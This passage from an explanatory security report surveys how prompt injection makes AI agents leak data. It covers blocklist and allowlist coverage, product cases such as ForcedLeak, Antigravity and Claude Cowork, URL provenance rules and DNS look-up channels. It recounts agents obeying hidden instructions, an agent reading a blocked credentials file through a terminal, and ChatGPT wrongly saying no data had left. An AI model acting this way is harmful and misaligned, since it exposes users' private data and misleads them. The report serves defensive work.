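| Software can open accounts or register domains automatically | +401% |
| Free web hosting | +88% |
| Discount larger by $1 | +49% |
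| Price lower by $1 | +6.6% |
| Restrictions on who may register | −63% |
| Email or phone check before purchase | −70% |

These are correlations, and the model did not include the registrar's size. A large registrar is probably more likely to offer automatic registration and would attract more customers of every kind, so the 401% figure may be much too high. In a second model, which compared malicious domains with ordinary ones, discounts and restrictions still made a clear difference, but the basic price didn't.

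How quickly registrars shut down malicious domains had almost no relation to where attackers bought them. In *INFERMAL*'s sample, domains lasted an average of 61 minutes after they reached a blocklist, or 70 minutes if the researchers also reported them to the registrar. The sample includes only domains that somebody took down within a month, so the average for all listed domains must be longer. For the domains in the sample, a blocklist entry was useful for about an hour, after which the takedown protected everyone, including people who used no blocklist.

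Some malware changes domains more systematically, by generating the names with a formula. The malware and its owner both run the formula, which usually depends on the date. The owner registers one or more of the resulting names, and the malware tries the generated names until one responds. The Conficker family generated 50,500 names on the day Kührer and colleagues tested it, and fewer than 5% were registered.

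This kind of churn is predictable once researchers have extracted the formula from the malware. The Norton list already contained at least 94.5% of a sample of the next month's names for three of the five families tested. (Virustracker, a public list that specialises in such names, had the highest share of unregistered entries for the same reason. Those entries weren't stale, because most of the names had never been in use.)

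An attacker who targets agents doesn't need a formula for generating domains. Malware uses one because it is already on the victim's machine when its old domain stops working, and it has to find the new one from there. A hostile email can include the address to use, and the next email can include a different one, so defenders have no formula they could use to predict the next address.

### The 89% claim

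ThreatCluster's *AI-Powered Phishing Campaigns Render Blocklists Ineffective* (August 2026) states that 89% of phishing domains are active for less than two days and only 6.5% last beyond 15 days. It is a summary that lists as its sources the news site BleepingComputer, the blocklist provider Spamhaus and the security company Push Security. OffSeq's *How AI-powered phishing killed blocklists for good* summarises an article of the same name, which it attributes to BleepingComputer, as arguing for detecting phishing in the browser instead. Push Security sells this kind of detection.

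Neither summary specifies who measured the domains, how many there were or what "active" means. The only traceable source for the 89% figure is therefore a news article, and the figure is weak evidence until somebody produces a dataset.

Blocklists could still be useful even if the figure is right. Suppose that, out of 100 domains, 89 last one day, 4.5 last eight days and 6.5 last 30 days. The 30-day domains would then account for 195 of the 320 days of activity, or 61%. At any given moment, most of the live domains would be ones that last long enough for a list to catch.

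*Scams overtake phishing as attacks grow shorter-lived* (Lagonsin, 2026) gives better-sourced evidence that turnover is speeding up. In data from the internet company Akamai, the average length of a phishing campaign fell from 48.3 days in late 2025 to 22 days in the second quarter of 2026, and replacement sites sometimes appeared within hours of a takedown. A campaign could last 22 days with domains that each last only two days if the attackers use many domains in turn.

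### A server that one agent contacts once

All these studies count only domains that somebody eventually discovered. A phishing page attracts many visitors, some of whom report it, but the stranger's server might receive a single request from Nadia's assistant and then go offline. If nobody discovers it, researchers can't include it in their reference collections, so published coverage figures are probably too high for leaks of this kind.

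The usual ways of finding a malicious domain also work less well here. Nadia won't report a leak she hasn't noticed, and a crawler may find only a blank page. Researchers found many malware domains by running captured samples in a sandbox, and they could similarly run a captured email through a test agent. But somebody would first have to recognise the email as hostile, and the test agent might not obey it.

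The number of victims matters a great deal. Suppose that each leak has the same independent chance *r* of leading to a report, and that the blocklist adds the domain immediately after the first report. If the attacker targets *n* agents one after another, the expected number that leak before the domain is listed is:

(1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ) ÷ *r*

| Agents targeted through one domain | Share protected if 1% of leaks lead to a report | Share protected if 0.1% do |
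|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 21% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 37% |

The reporting rates are invented, and real lists take time to add a domain, but neither affects the first row. The first victim always loses the data if victims' reports are the only way to find a domain.

### Do attackers reuse their domains?

Defenders of blocklists reply that attackers rarely set up a new server for each victim. Kührer and colleagues noted that although tens of thousands of new malware samples appeared each day, there were far fewer new variants with different control domains. Abuse.ch had listed 23.3% of the domains in its comparison before they appeared in the sandbox, so a victim who encountered the malware at the time of the sandbox run would have been protected from those domains.

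Attackers who change domains may still register the new ones in a similar way. *INFERMAL* describes earlier research that started from a few known malicious domains and looked for others with matching registration patterns. Blocklists later included 73% of the domains this research found. A blocklist that used such patterns could block an attacker's domain before its first use, whereas victims can report a domain only after it has been used.

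A firm can also block the servers that attackers' domains share. Udinmwen (2026), in *US financial sector hit by 40,000 phishing URLs in H1 2026*, reports that one hosting company in the Seychelles came to carry 3% of phishing against US financial firms within six months. Blocking that company's network addresses would stop every domain hosted there, though 3% is a small share. Other hosts are harder to block because they also serve legitimate customers. CircleID's *Phishing Has Moved Below the Registrable Domain, but Abuse Policy Has Not* found nearly a third of 29,300 phishing indicators on hosting platforms of this kind.

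There is evidence of reuse, but mostly among attackers who run large campaigns. Attackers reuse domains for convenience, and they could buy new ones for $2 each if blocklists started to reduce their number of victims. If the stranger buys a domain only to rob Nadia's firm, it will almost certainly not be on a blocklist in time, unless something about its registration marks it as suspicious.

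## Leaks through services that no blocklist would refuse

The stranger who emailed Nadia may not need to buy a domain. Anyone can create a Google form for free, and its address is on a Google domain that many firms use every day. If the hidden instructions tell Nadia's assistant to submit her bank figures through one, a blocklist won't stop the request, because blocking the domain would also cut off everyone who uses Google's documents for ordinary work.

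In five well-known products, researchers have demonstrated leaks that got past the vendor's controls without exploiting a gap in any blocklist. In four of the five, the vendor had a list of approved destinations, so those cases also test allowlists. None of the five is a report of a real theft. Four of the demonstrations come from PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI products and benefits from publicity about their flaws.

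### Services that anyone can use

Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, had a content security policy, which is a list of the sites from which a browser may load images and other material for a page. The list included docs.google.com. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes an attack in which a user asked for a summary of recent mail and one of the emails contained hidden instructions. The assistant's answer included an image whose address was a link that submits the attacker's Google form, filled in with text from the user's other emails. When the browser tried to load the image, it submitted the form, which recorded the text. The user didn't have to click anything or open the malicious email, and a single answer leaked parts of more than 40 emails.

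An approved Google domain collects data for anyone who creates a form, but Superhuman had assumed it would only supply images. PromptArmor reported the flaw on Friday, December 5, 2025. Superhuman turned off the vulnerable features the following Monday, released its first fix on Tuesday and finished the fixes in January. The assistant's web search also needed repair because it could open any address, including one on the attacker's own domain.

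The same trick worked a few months later on OpenAI's Codex, which had just gained plugins for email and other everyday work. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* reports that OpenAI learned of the flaw on April 21, 2026, and had fixed it by the time the details came out a month later.

Google's code editor, Antigravity, let its agent's browser visit only approved sites. The default list included webhook.site, a service developers use for testing, where anyone can create an address and read every request sent to it. In PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, hidden instructions in a programming guide got the agent to collect cloud credentials and pieces of code, then open a webhook.site address that contained them. A setting was supposed to stop the agent from reading the credentials file, but the agent read it with a terminal command.

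At the time, Google mostly responded by warning new Antigravity users about the risk of data theft. Willison found that Google's page for bug reports also listed such leaks as a known issue that the company was working to fix. Deleting webhook.site from the list would have closed this route, but PromptArmor had found three others that didn't need the browser. Willison advised giving coding agents only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits, which reduces the damage whichever route the data takes.

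In the third case, the data leaked through the vendor's own service. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the user's real one. The machine blocked almost all outside domains but allowed Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use Claude. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published in January 2026, two days after the product's release, describes an attack that used this exception. Hidden instructions in a document supplied the attacker's API key, a code that identifies which account a request belongs to. Cowork then uploaded a confidential loan estimate to the attacker's account without asking the user for approval.

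Here the network rule treated every request to Anthropic as if it were made on the user's behalf. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the flaw in Claude's chat product, and according to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic then acknowledged the risk in Cowork too and began updating the virtual machine.

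### An approved domain that had expired

Salesforce sells software for keeping customer records, and its Agentforce agents answer questions about those records. Companies can put a Salesforce contact form on their websites, and each submission becomes a sales lead. Researchers at Noma Security hid instructions in one submission. When an employee asked Agentforce about the lead, the agent gathered other leads' email addresses and added them to an image's URL.

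Salesforce's content security policy should have blocked the image, but it still allowed my-salesforce-cms.com, a domain whose registration had expired. The researchers registered the domain, and the browser sent the data to their server. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, quotes Noma as saying that without this gap the theft "would have been impossible". The flaw, known as ForcedLeak, received a severity score of 9.4, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*.

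A blocklist would probably have missed this domain too, because it had a Salesforce-like name and had previously been approved, and no victim had reported it.

Salesforce took the domain back, as The Hacker News (2025) reports, and corrected its list. It also began enforcing a second check on September 8, 2025. PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains that the software now removes any web address that isn't on a trusted list from an agent's answer before the browser displays it. An image with an unapproved address therefore never loads.

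The new check is also an allowlist, so it could fail in the same way if a trusted domain expired. It covers what the agent displays in Salesforce's web app, but not what the agent does through its tools. Administrators also had to add every outside domain their agents needed or risk disruption, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*.

### Messages to the user's own inbox

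Microsoft says its office agent, Copilot Cowork, asks for permission before it sends an email or posts a message in Teams, the company's chat program. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (May 2026) found that the agent sent emails and Teams messages without asking if the recipient was the user, and that the user couldn't change this behaviour.

The exception carries a risk even though users can already read their own files, because the messages could contain images from outside websites. PromptArmor hid five lines of instructions in an 81-line file that a user might download to teach the agent a new task. When the user asked for a review of the week's work, the agent fetched links that let anyone who had them download recent files without logging in. The agent put these links into the addresses of images on the attacker's site and sent the images to the user in a Teams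 message. When the user opened the message, the image requests carried the links to the attacker, who could then download the files.

The attack worked in all five trials. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked more files than the automatically selected model because it searched more thoroughly for the user's recent documents.

PromptArmor treated the flaw as a risk in the product's design instead of a single bug, and it doesn't describe any fix by Microsoft. Administrators can stop the agent from obtaining the links by blocking downloads from SharePoint, where many firms keep their files. But this greatly restricts users, who can then view the affected files only in a browser and can't print them or open them in Word or Excel.

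Unlike in the other cases, a blocklist could have stopped this leak, because the data went to the attacker's own site. The blocklist would have had to include the domain already, and the resolver that handled Teams' requests would have had to use it. An allowlist around the agent would have had no effect, because the agent contacted only Microsoft.

### One domain, many accounts

A network control can use a domain name to identify the company that runs a service, but not the customer account that will receive the data. Google, Anthropic and webhook.site each accepted data and made it available to the owner of the form, account or address, as they do for any customer. ForcedLeak also shows that the company behind a domain name can change from one year to the next.

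Allowlists are as vulnerable to these leaks as blocklists. If a firm needs docs.google.com, either kind of list will allow it, along with any Google Form a stranger has created there. Willison, writing about a tool that can restrict Claude to approved domains, warned that choosing domains that can't be used to leak data "turns out to be a tricky proposition".

In the earlier illustration, 40 of 100 attempted leaks went to reputable services, but attackers can change that share in response to the control. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an agent that would open any address it composed, so the researchers used their own domain. If Atlassian blocked unknown domains, an attacker could try a free online form instead. In the worst case, all 100 attempts go to an approved service that accepts data from strangers, and an allowlist stops none of them.

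To switch, attackers still have to find a service that the agent can reach. This is easy if the agent uses a vendor's published default allowlist, and harder if it is an expenses agent with an allowlist of four domains.

### Phishing pages on free hosting

Five demonstrations can't show how often attackers use reputable services. Phishing offers a much larger sample, because phishers have long built fake pages with free website builders. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* (Saha Roy, Karanjit and Nilizadeh, 2022) tracked 31,405 such pages on 17 services over six months and compared them with an equal number of phishing pages on other domains, which it calls self-hosted. All the links came from Twitter and Facebook. The researchers didn't report the pages to blocklists, to avoid influencing the results.

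Within a week, Google Safe Browsing listed 18.4% of the pages on free services and 74.2% of the self-hosted pages. The median delay was about six hours for the first group and 51 minutes for the second. Three other blocklists also did worse on free services. Coverage varied a great deal by host:

| Service | Phishing pages | Listed by Google Safe Browsing | Removed by the service |
|---|---|---|---|
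| Weebly | 7,031 | 60.1% | 58.6% |
| 000webhost | 5,934 | 68.0% | 59.0% |
| Google Forms | 1,397 | 39.5% | 12.0% |
| Google Sites | 2,247 | 25.0% | 7.8% |
| SharePoint | 2,181 | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| WordPress | 786 | 11.0% | 5.1% |

These figures don't fit the overall coverage rate of 18.4%. Weighted by the number of pages, the rates for all 17 services average about 45%. Saha Roy and colleagues also write that Google had listed about 31% of the pages within 24 hours, which is impossible if it had listed only 18.4% after a week. The gap between free services and self-hosted pages could therefore be as small as 29 percentage points or as large as 56. It is substantial either way, but the 18.4% figure shouldn't be quoted on its own.

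Pages on free services are hard to find for several reasons. They share the host's domain, so they don't look new. The median domain age in a sample of these pages was 13.7 years, compared with 71 days for self-hosted phishing. They also share the host's security certificate, so a search for newly issued certificates, like the one Kaur and colleagues used to find scam sites, would miss them. Google had indexed only 4.1% of the pages in an earlier collection.

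Protective DNS also can't block single pages. It can block one customer's subdomain of 000webhost.com, but every Google form is on docs.google.com, so it can't block one form without blocking them all. Only a control that checks complete addresses can achieve the 39.5% coverage of Google Forms.

### Malware that uses ordinary web services

Malware is again the closer comparison with a compromised agent. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Yao, Fuller and colleagues analysed 3,000 random samples of Windows malware, 1,000 each from 2020, 2021 and 2022. They separated samples that used only ordinary web applications, such as Google Drive or Discord, from those that contacted servers they classed as the attackers' own. They ignored samples that visited a well-known site only to test the internet connection.

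Of the 3,000 samples, 86.6% used only attackers' servers, 12.2% used only web applications and 1.2% used both. The share that used only web applications more than tripled in two years. The last column is calculated from the study's counts. It covers only the samples that sent out files or other data, and counts a sample twice if it sent both.

| Year | Samples using only web applications | Their share of samples that sent data out |
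|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5.3% | 3% (8 of 255) |
| 2021 | 14.1% | 8% (40 of 488) |
| 2022 | 17.3% | 10% (56 of 570) |

These results are fairly good for blocklists, since even in 2022 about nine in ten of the samples that sent data out used at least one server that a blocklist could reasonably contain. A count by Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, is less favourable. According to SC Media's *Web services increasingly leveraged in malware attacks*, at least 25% of more than 400 malware families abused legitimate web services, and programs that steal information did so most often. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because Recorded Future counted families rather than samples, so a rare family counts as much as a common one.

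Attackers may also find the switch easier with agents than with malware. A malware author has to write code for each web service and usually wants a channel that can carry commands back to the victim's machine. Nadia's assistant can already use websites, and a leak takes only one outgoing message.

Reputable services can be slow to remove attackers' material. In a larger set of 10,000 samples, many of which a security company had flagged as suspicious, Yao and colleagues found 893 that abused 29 web applications. They reported 129 files, posts and other items still online, and the providers had removed 65 by the time of the paper. Google took an average of 138 days to respond and GitHub 103. Together they removed 12 of 69 items. Georgia Tech (2023) later put the overall removal rate at 79.8%. By contrast, the malicious domains in *INFERMAL*'s sample lasted about an hour after listing.

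### How allowlists can be made stricter

Supporters of allowlists can reply that these vendors approved too much. PromptArmor suggests several questions to ask before approving a domain. Can users create addresses there and monitor the requests? Does it accept uploads with a key that an attacker could supply? Can an agent submit data to a place the attacker controls? Webhook.site fails on the first question, Anthropic's API on the second and docs.google.com on the third.

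The table applies four common remedies to the five cases, assuming that each remedy covers only the product's existing control.

| Case | Exact host names | Read-only methods | Removing the entry | Rule on the account or path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Cowork | No | Yes | Yes, if Cowork can work without it | Yes |
| Antigravity | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| ForcedLeak | No | No | Yes | No |
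| Copilot Cowork | No | No | No | No |

Listing exact host names, which guards against careless wildcards, would have stopped none of the leaks. The attackers used a host that the list approved or, in ForcedLeak, bought the whole domain.

Limiting an agent to read-only HTTP methods such as GET does little to stop leaks through Google Forms, because a form can accept an answer through an ordinary page request. The limit is more useful for software registries such as npm, which coding agents need for downloads. Anyone with a free account can publish a package on npm, so a compromised agent could publish private data as a package, but a proxy that allows only downloads would block this.

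Removing allowlist entries that no task needs would have stopped the leak in at least three cases. Regular audits can find these entries, including domains that have expired or changed hands. Salesforce could have found its expired domain by checking that it still owned every domain it had listed as its own.

But a firm can't remove a service that its agents need. Instead, it can limit the approval to its own account. If Nadia's firm has an agent that must use Anthropic's API, a proxy outside the sandbox can decrypt each request, read the API key and refuse any key that isn't the firm's. Alternatively, the proxy could replace whatever key the agent supplies with the firm's own, so the file would end up in the firm's account, where the stranger couldn't read it.

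This works well when a request contains something that identifies the account, such as an API key. A Google form's address identifies the form but not its owner, so the proxy would need a list of the firm's own forms, which somebody would have to update whenever a colleague created one. The proxy also has to decrypt the traffic, which creates the risks to passwords and private files described earlier.

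An agent logged in to the firm's own GitHub account could still leak a confidential file by putting it in a public repository, where anyone could read it without an account. The firm would therefore also have to limit what its agents can publish or share from approved accounts.

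## Data carried in web addresses and DNS look-ups

A firm can limit what its agents upload and publish, but an agent also gives away information when it reads. When an agent opens a page, the site receives the address it requested. When an agent looks up a domain name, the domain's owner can see the name, even if a firewall then blocks the connection. An attacker who controls the site or domain can therefore receive stolen data placed in the address or the name.

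### Why designers limit leaks they can't eliminate

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, described leaks like these half a century before AI agents existed. The paper imagines a customer who gives private data to a program that somebody else owns. The confinement problem is how to ensure that the program does its job without passing the data to its owner. A leak is harder to notice than a mistake because it usually leaves no evidence, such as a wrong answer. Nadia has the same problem, since she gets her summary whether or not the assistant has sent her bank figures to a stranger.

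Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three classes:

- **Storage:** the program writes something, such as a file, that its owner can read later.
- **Legitimate channels:** the program hides information in something its owner is entitled to receive, such as the bill for its services.
- **Covert channels:** the program uses something that was never meant to carry information, such as its effect on the computer's speed.

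Security engineers now use "covert channel" more broadly, for any way of passing information through something not meant to carry it.

The surest defence is to forbid the program to call any other program, but Lampson considered this quite impractical. Weakening a channel doesn't close it, because a sender can reliably get a message through with any signal above zero. For customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson suggested the easier alternative of limiting how much a channel can carry. For example, a standard form for bills might cut the hidden information to a few bits or tens of bits, while removing it completely would take much more drastic measures. Steven Lipner reached a similar view in 1975. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he thought that designers could close the first two classes without slowing a system much, but that closing covert channels seemed to slow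 it unreasonably.

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Suppose an agent opens *k* pages and chooses each from *n* permitted addresses. Leaving aside the timing of the requests, its choices can convey at most:

*k* × log₂ *n* bits

An agent that fetches three pages, choosing each from eight addresses, can leak at most nine bits, enough to distinguish 512 possibilities. Halving the number of pages halves that limit, while halving the number of addresses removes only one bit per page. Capping requests is therefore often more effective than reducing the number of allowed addresses.

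How much leakage is acceptable depends on the secret. A single bit could reveal whether Nadia's firm has missed a loan payment, although even nine bits couldn't hold her correspondence with the bank.

### Two ways for an address to leak

In the simplest leak, the agent puts private text in an address it composes, as Nadia's assistant did. The site receives that text even if the agent ignores the reply. A less obvious leak uses only addresses that contain nothing private. The attacker prepares several pages and learns something from which one the agent chooses. The first kind can carry far more information. Anthropic's web fetch tool, for instance, accepts addresses of up to 250 characters, which can hold hundreds of times as much as a choice between eight links.

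URL provenance rules are very good at stopping the first kind of leak. They can only reduce the second, because an agent that may open more than one page can still leak data through its choice of page.

### Anthropic's rule and the links it trusted

Anthropic introduced its web fetch tool in September 2025 with a URL provenance rule. Under the rule as originally described in Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude could fetch an address only if it had already appeared in the conversation. The address could come from the user's messages, from tools that the developer's own software ran, or from the results of earlier searches and fetches. Claude could not fetch addresses that it composed itself or that came from code running on Anthropic's servers.

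Willison (2025) saw a weakness in this rule, because developers often paste untrusted text into what the model receives as the user's message. If Nadia's assistant worked this way, an address in the stranger's email would count as one that Nadia had supplied. But the address couldn't contain her bank figures, because the stranger doesn't know them. Willison thought the ban on composed addresses gave the most protection against common attacks, and confirmed in a test that Anthropic's consumer app enforced it too.

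The rule's more serious flaw became public in July 2026. The tool allowed links found on any page it had already fetched, and Willison (2026) describes how Ayush Paul exploited this against Claude's chat product. Paul built a site that got Claude to follow a series of generated links, and its choice of links revealed the user's name, home city and employer, which Claude had access to through its memories of past conversations. Paul showed the hostile page only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, much as phishing sites hide from crawlers.

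Claude leaked the information by choosing between addresses the attacker had written. None of the addresses contained private data when the attacker wrote them, and Claude followed the rule throughout. The rule didn't prevent the leak because it was based on the assumption that an address Claude hadn't composed couldn't give anything away.

Anthropic fixed the flaw by stopping the tool from following links in the pages it fetches. According to Willison, the tool can now open only addresses that the user enters or that Anthropic's search tool returns. Anthropic paid Paul no bounty, saying its own staff had already identified the problem.

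The fix makes the tool less convenient. If Nadia asks Claude for a supplier's prices, Claude can read the supplier's home page but can't follow the link to the price list unless a search also returns that address or Nadia pastes it in. Some risk also remains, because Claude can still choose between search results. An attacker would need to get suitable pages into those results to exploit this, which is harder than generating links on demand.

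Anthropic warned from the start that the rule left some risk, and recommended the tool only for trusted settings or data that isn't sensitive. It also suggested turning the tool off, capping the number of fetches or restricting them to known safe domains. In the formula above, the cap limits *k* and the restriction limits *n*. The tool had no cap unless developers set one.

Where a credential comes from can matter as much as where an address comes from. In the Claude Cowork leak, the agent uploaded files to Anthropic's service with an attacker's API key. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine that accepts only the machine's own session token. The check has to run there because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers' requests.

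### Three years of reports to OpenAI

OpenAI took longer to adopt its rule. Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who had also reported the Anthropic API leak, told OpenAI in early 2023 that ChatGPT could leak data by loading an image. According to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, the company showed little interest in a fix. Microsoft received the same report about Bing Chat and restricted its images with a content security policy in May 2023.

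In December 2023, OpenAI added a check for whether an image was "safe" before ChatGPT displayed it. Willison (2023) found this a bit strange, because OpenAI could simply have blocked all images from outside domains. OpenAI didn't explain how the check worked and hadn't added it to the macOS and iOS apps. Rehberger reported ways around the check in October 2024. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* explains that the flaw mattered more by then because an attacker could also reach the user's chat history. OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025.

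Researchers at the security company Radware also found two leaks, ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent. After ShadowLeak, OpenAI restricted how ChatGPT could alter a web address. The press report *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* says that ZombieAgent worked because the restriction still allowed very small changes, so the agent could leak data a little at a time over many requests. OpenAI then limited which links in emails ChatGPT may open, mainly to those in a public index.

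Over the course of these repairs, OpenAI first tried to recognise dangerous addresses, then limited how the agent could change an address, and finally checked whether the exact address existed independently of the conversation.

### OpenAI's check against a public index

In January 2026, OpenAI published a post for general readers and a technical paper on its current rule, the crawler check described earlier. If the crawler hasn't seen the exact address, the system either tells the agent to try another site or shows the user the address with a warning that it may include information from the conversation.

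OpenAI rejected a simple list of trusted sites for two reasons. Many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link that starts on a trusted domain can end on an attacker's. A strict list would also produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

The second problem may also affect OpenAI's own rule. Many links in business email, such as those for downloading invoices, are unique to the recipient, so a public crawler won't have found them. If Nadia's assistant often needs such links, she will see frequent warnings about harmless ones and may pay less attention to a warning about a harmful one.

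Besides chat, OpenAI applies the rule to pages and bookmarks that the agent opens in its Atlas browser, and to searches and page visits in its Deep Research tool. Small applications that ChatGPT builds run in a sandbox that asks for the user's consent if it detects unexpected communication.

OpenAI claims only that the rule prevents an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself. It doesn't make the page trustworthy or stop prompt injection. It also leaves the choice of page as a possible signal, because an attacker's site can have many pages in the index. Embrace The Red notes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges this, and proposes two ways to reduce it. The system could reuse a saved copy of a page for a few minutes instead of fetching it again, or it could refuse to open the same address twice in one session. Rehberger hadn't tested whether OpenAI already does either.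 (Anthropic's tool saves copies of pages to improve performance, which may have a similar effect.)

Rehberger also worries that some of OpenAI's developers may not know about the check and may release a feature without it. The missing check in the macOS and iOS apps shows that this can happen.

The table compares OpenAI's rule with Anthropic's rule for Claude's chat product after the July repair.

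| Address | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Composed by the agent and containing private data | Refused | Warning, or the agent tries another site |
| Entered by the user | Allowed | Allowed, as Embrace The Red understands it |
| Returned by a search | Allowed | Allowed if the index contains it |
| Linked from a page the agent has read | Refused, unless a search also returned it | Allowed if the index contains it |
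| Main remaining risk | Choice between search results | Choice between indexed pages, and users who accept a warning |

OpenAI's rule is better for browsing because it lets an agent follow links from one public page to the next. Anthropic's rule gives an attacker's site fewer opportunities to offer the agent a choice. Nobody appears to have measured how much information either rule still lets through, so it's unclear which is safer overall.

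OpenAI also offers a stricter option called Lockdown Mode, which it first announced in February 2026. Willison reports that it limits outbound requests that could carry data to an attacker, and that OpenAI has made it available to free and paid personal accounts.

### A leak through a download counter

An attacker can sometimes get data from an agent's requests even when those requests go to someone else's site. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) records a flaw in Claude Code, which had approved all of huggingface.co, a site for sharing AI models. The agent's fetch tool could therefore open any page there without asking the user, including files in an attacker's repository. Hugging Face counts downloads, so a compromised agent could leak private data by changing the download counts on those files.

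This is close to Lampson's first class of leak, in which a program writes something that its owner reads later. Each read changed a number on somebody else's server, although the agent seemed only to be reading. The approval covered every page on a reputable host, as if all of them were equally safe to fetch. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163, and GitLab rates it as medium severity.

A blocklist would not have helped, since no firm that works with AI models would block Hugging Face. A check against a public index might not have helped either, because the attacker's files could be public. Approving particular paths instead of the whole host would address the cause GitLab identifies, as long as strangers can't create pages under those paths.

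### Why a look-up escapes before a connection

A DNS look-up can leak data from a machine that isn't allowed to connect to anything outside. Suppose a compromised agent runs a program that tries to reach a name under the stranger's domain:

1. The program asks the firm's resolver for the network address that belongs to the name.
2. If the resolver has no saved answer, it finds the authoritative server for the domain, which is the server that the domain's owner has chosen to answer such questions.
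3. The resolver sends that server the requested name and receives a reply.
4. The program tries to connect to the address in the reply, and the firewall allows or refuses the connection.

The owner of a domain can answer DNS look-ups for any name that ends in it, including one that nobody has used before. The agent can therefore put data in the name it looks up. The resolver passes that name to the owner's server, so the data gets out even though the sandboxed program never contacts the server itself. A firewall that refuses the program's connection after the look-up is too late.

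A firewall that checks only connections can't stop the leak, even if the domain is on its blocklist. Protective DNS can stop it by refusing a listed domain at the second step, before the name leaves the firm. But if the domain is too new to be listed, protective DNS passes the data on like any other resolver.

### Three products that left look-ups open

Researchers demonstrated DNS leaks in coding and data-analysis tools from three large vendors. As with the leaks through reputable services, none of these demonstrations involved a real theft.

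| Product | Assumption that failed | What the demonstration exposed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Simple network commands are safe to run without approval | An API key | June 6, 2025, 11 days after the report |
| ChatGPT's code runtime | Blocking direct connections isolates the runtime | A patient's name and medical assessment | Complete by February 20, 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, sandbox mode | Look-ups can stay open if connections are restricted | Sample customer records and credentials | April 15, 2026, over seven months after the report |

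Claude Code normally asked for permission before running a shell command, but ran some automatically because they seemed harmless. Rehberger found that several of these commands could look up a domain name, as Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes. Instructions hidden in a source file then got the agent to send a key from the developer's machine in a look-up. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), the official record of the flaw, attributes it to an overly broad list of safe commands. Rehberger had proposed removing the network commands from that list, so that users would have to approve them.

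Rehberger also noticed that Claude refused to contact domains well known in security testing but accepted an ordinary domain he owned. In effect, the model had learned a small blocklist, and like most blocklists, it didn't cover unfamiliar domains.

ChatGPT can run code to analyse a user's files, and OpenAI had blocked that code from making direct connections to the internet. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) showed that DNS look-ups still worked and could carry data out. The researchers built a custom version of ChatGPT that acted as a personal doctor. When a user uploaded laboratory results and described some symptoms, the researchers' server received the patient's name and the model's assessment. An outsider could also use the channel to send commands to the runtime.

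ChatGPT normally shows the user what it will send, and where, before a custom version contacts an outside service. It showed nothing here because the model treated the runtime as unable to send data out. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT said it hadn't. An agent's denial is therefore poor evidence that no data leaked. OpenAI told Check Point Research that it had already found the underlying problem itself.

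Amazon's case took the longest to resolve. AgentCore runs code for AI agents, and AWS had advertised its sandbox mode as providing "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust (2026) reported on September 1, 2025 that programs in the sandbox could still look up public domain names. AWS released a fix on November 1 but soon withdrew it. In December, it decided to change the documentation instead, explaining that the sandbox needed look-ups to reach Amazon's storage service. BeyondTrust published its findings in March 2026, and AWS closed the channel the following month.

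The sandbox needed to look up Amazon's storage service, but not every other name on the internet. In a test on April 26, Gebala found that the sandbox resolved Amazon's own names and refused the outside names tested (*AWS Bedrock AgentCore*).

BeyondTrust also found that the damage from such a leak depends heavily on what the code is allowed to read. The default role in AWS's starter kit gave the code access to all the storage and secrets in the customer's account. An agent that can read only one folder can leak only that folder, whichever channel the attacker uses.

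### The private network that still resolved names

While the sandbox remained open, AWS advised customers who needed complete isolation to use VPC mode, which runs the code inside the customer's own private network. Gebala tested this mode in a network with no route to the internet. Connections to outside sites failed, but the code could still look up google.com because Amazon's resolver forwarded the query.

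Gebala's experiment, which cost $0.08 in total, didn't include a hostile server, so it showed an open path but not a completed leak. Gebala then added a DNS firewall that allowed only Amazon's domain names. The same code could no longer look up google.com but could still look up Amazon's services.

AWS's advice wasn't wrong, since AWS also said that VPC mode lets customers control DNS look-ups, but customers have to set up that control themselves. Someone who moved an agent to a private network and checked only that outside connections failed could easily conclude that the agent was isolated.

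### How much detection can catch

A firm that can't restrict look-ups can at least watch for unusual ones. Many detectors match patterns typical of known tools, but an attacker can avoid those patterns. Paxson and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Comprehensive Bounds on Surreptitious Communication Over DNS*, instead calculate an upper limit on how much information a domain could have received, whatever method the sender used.

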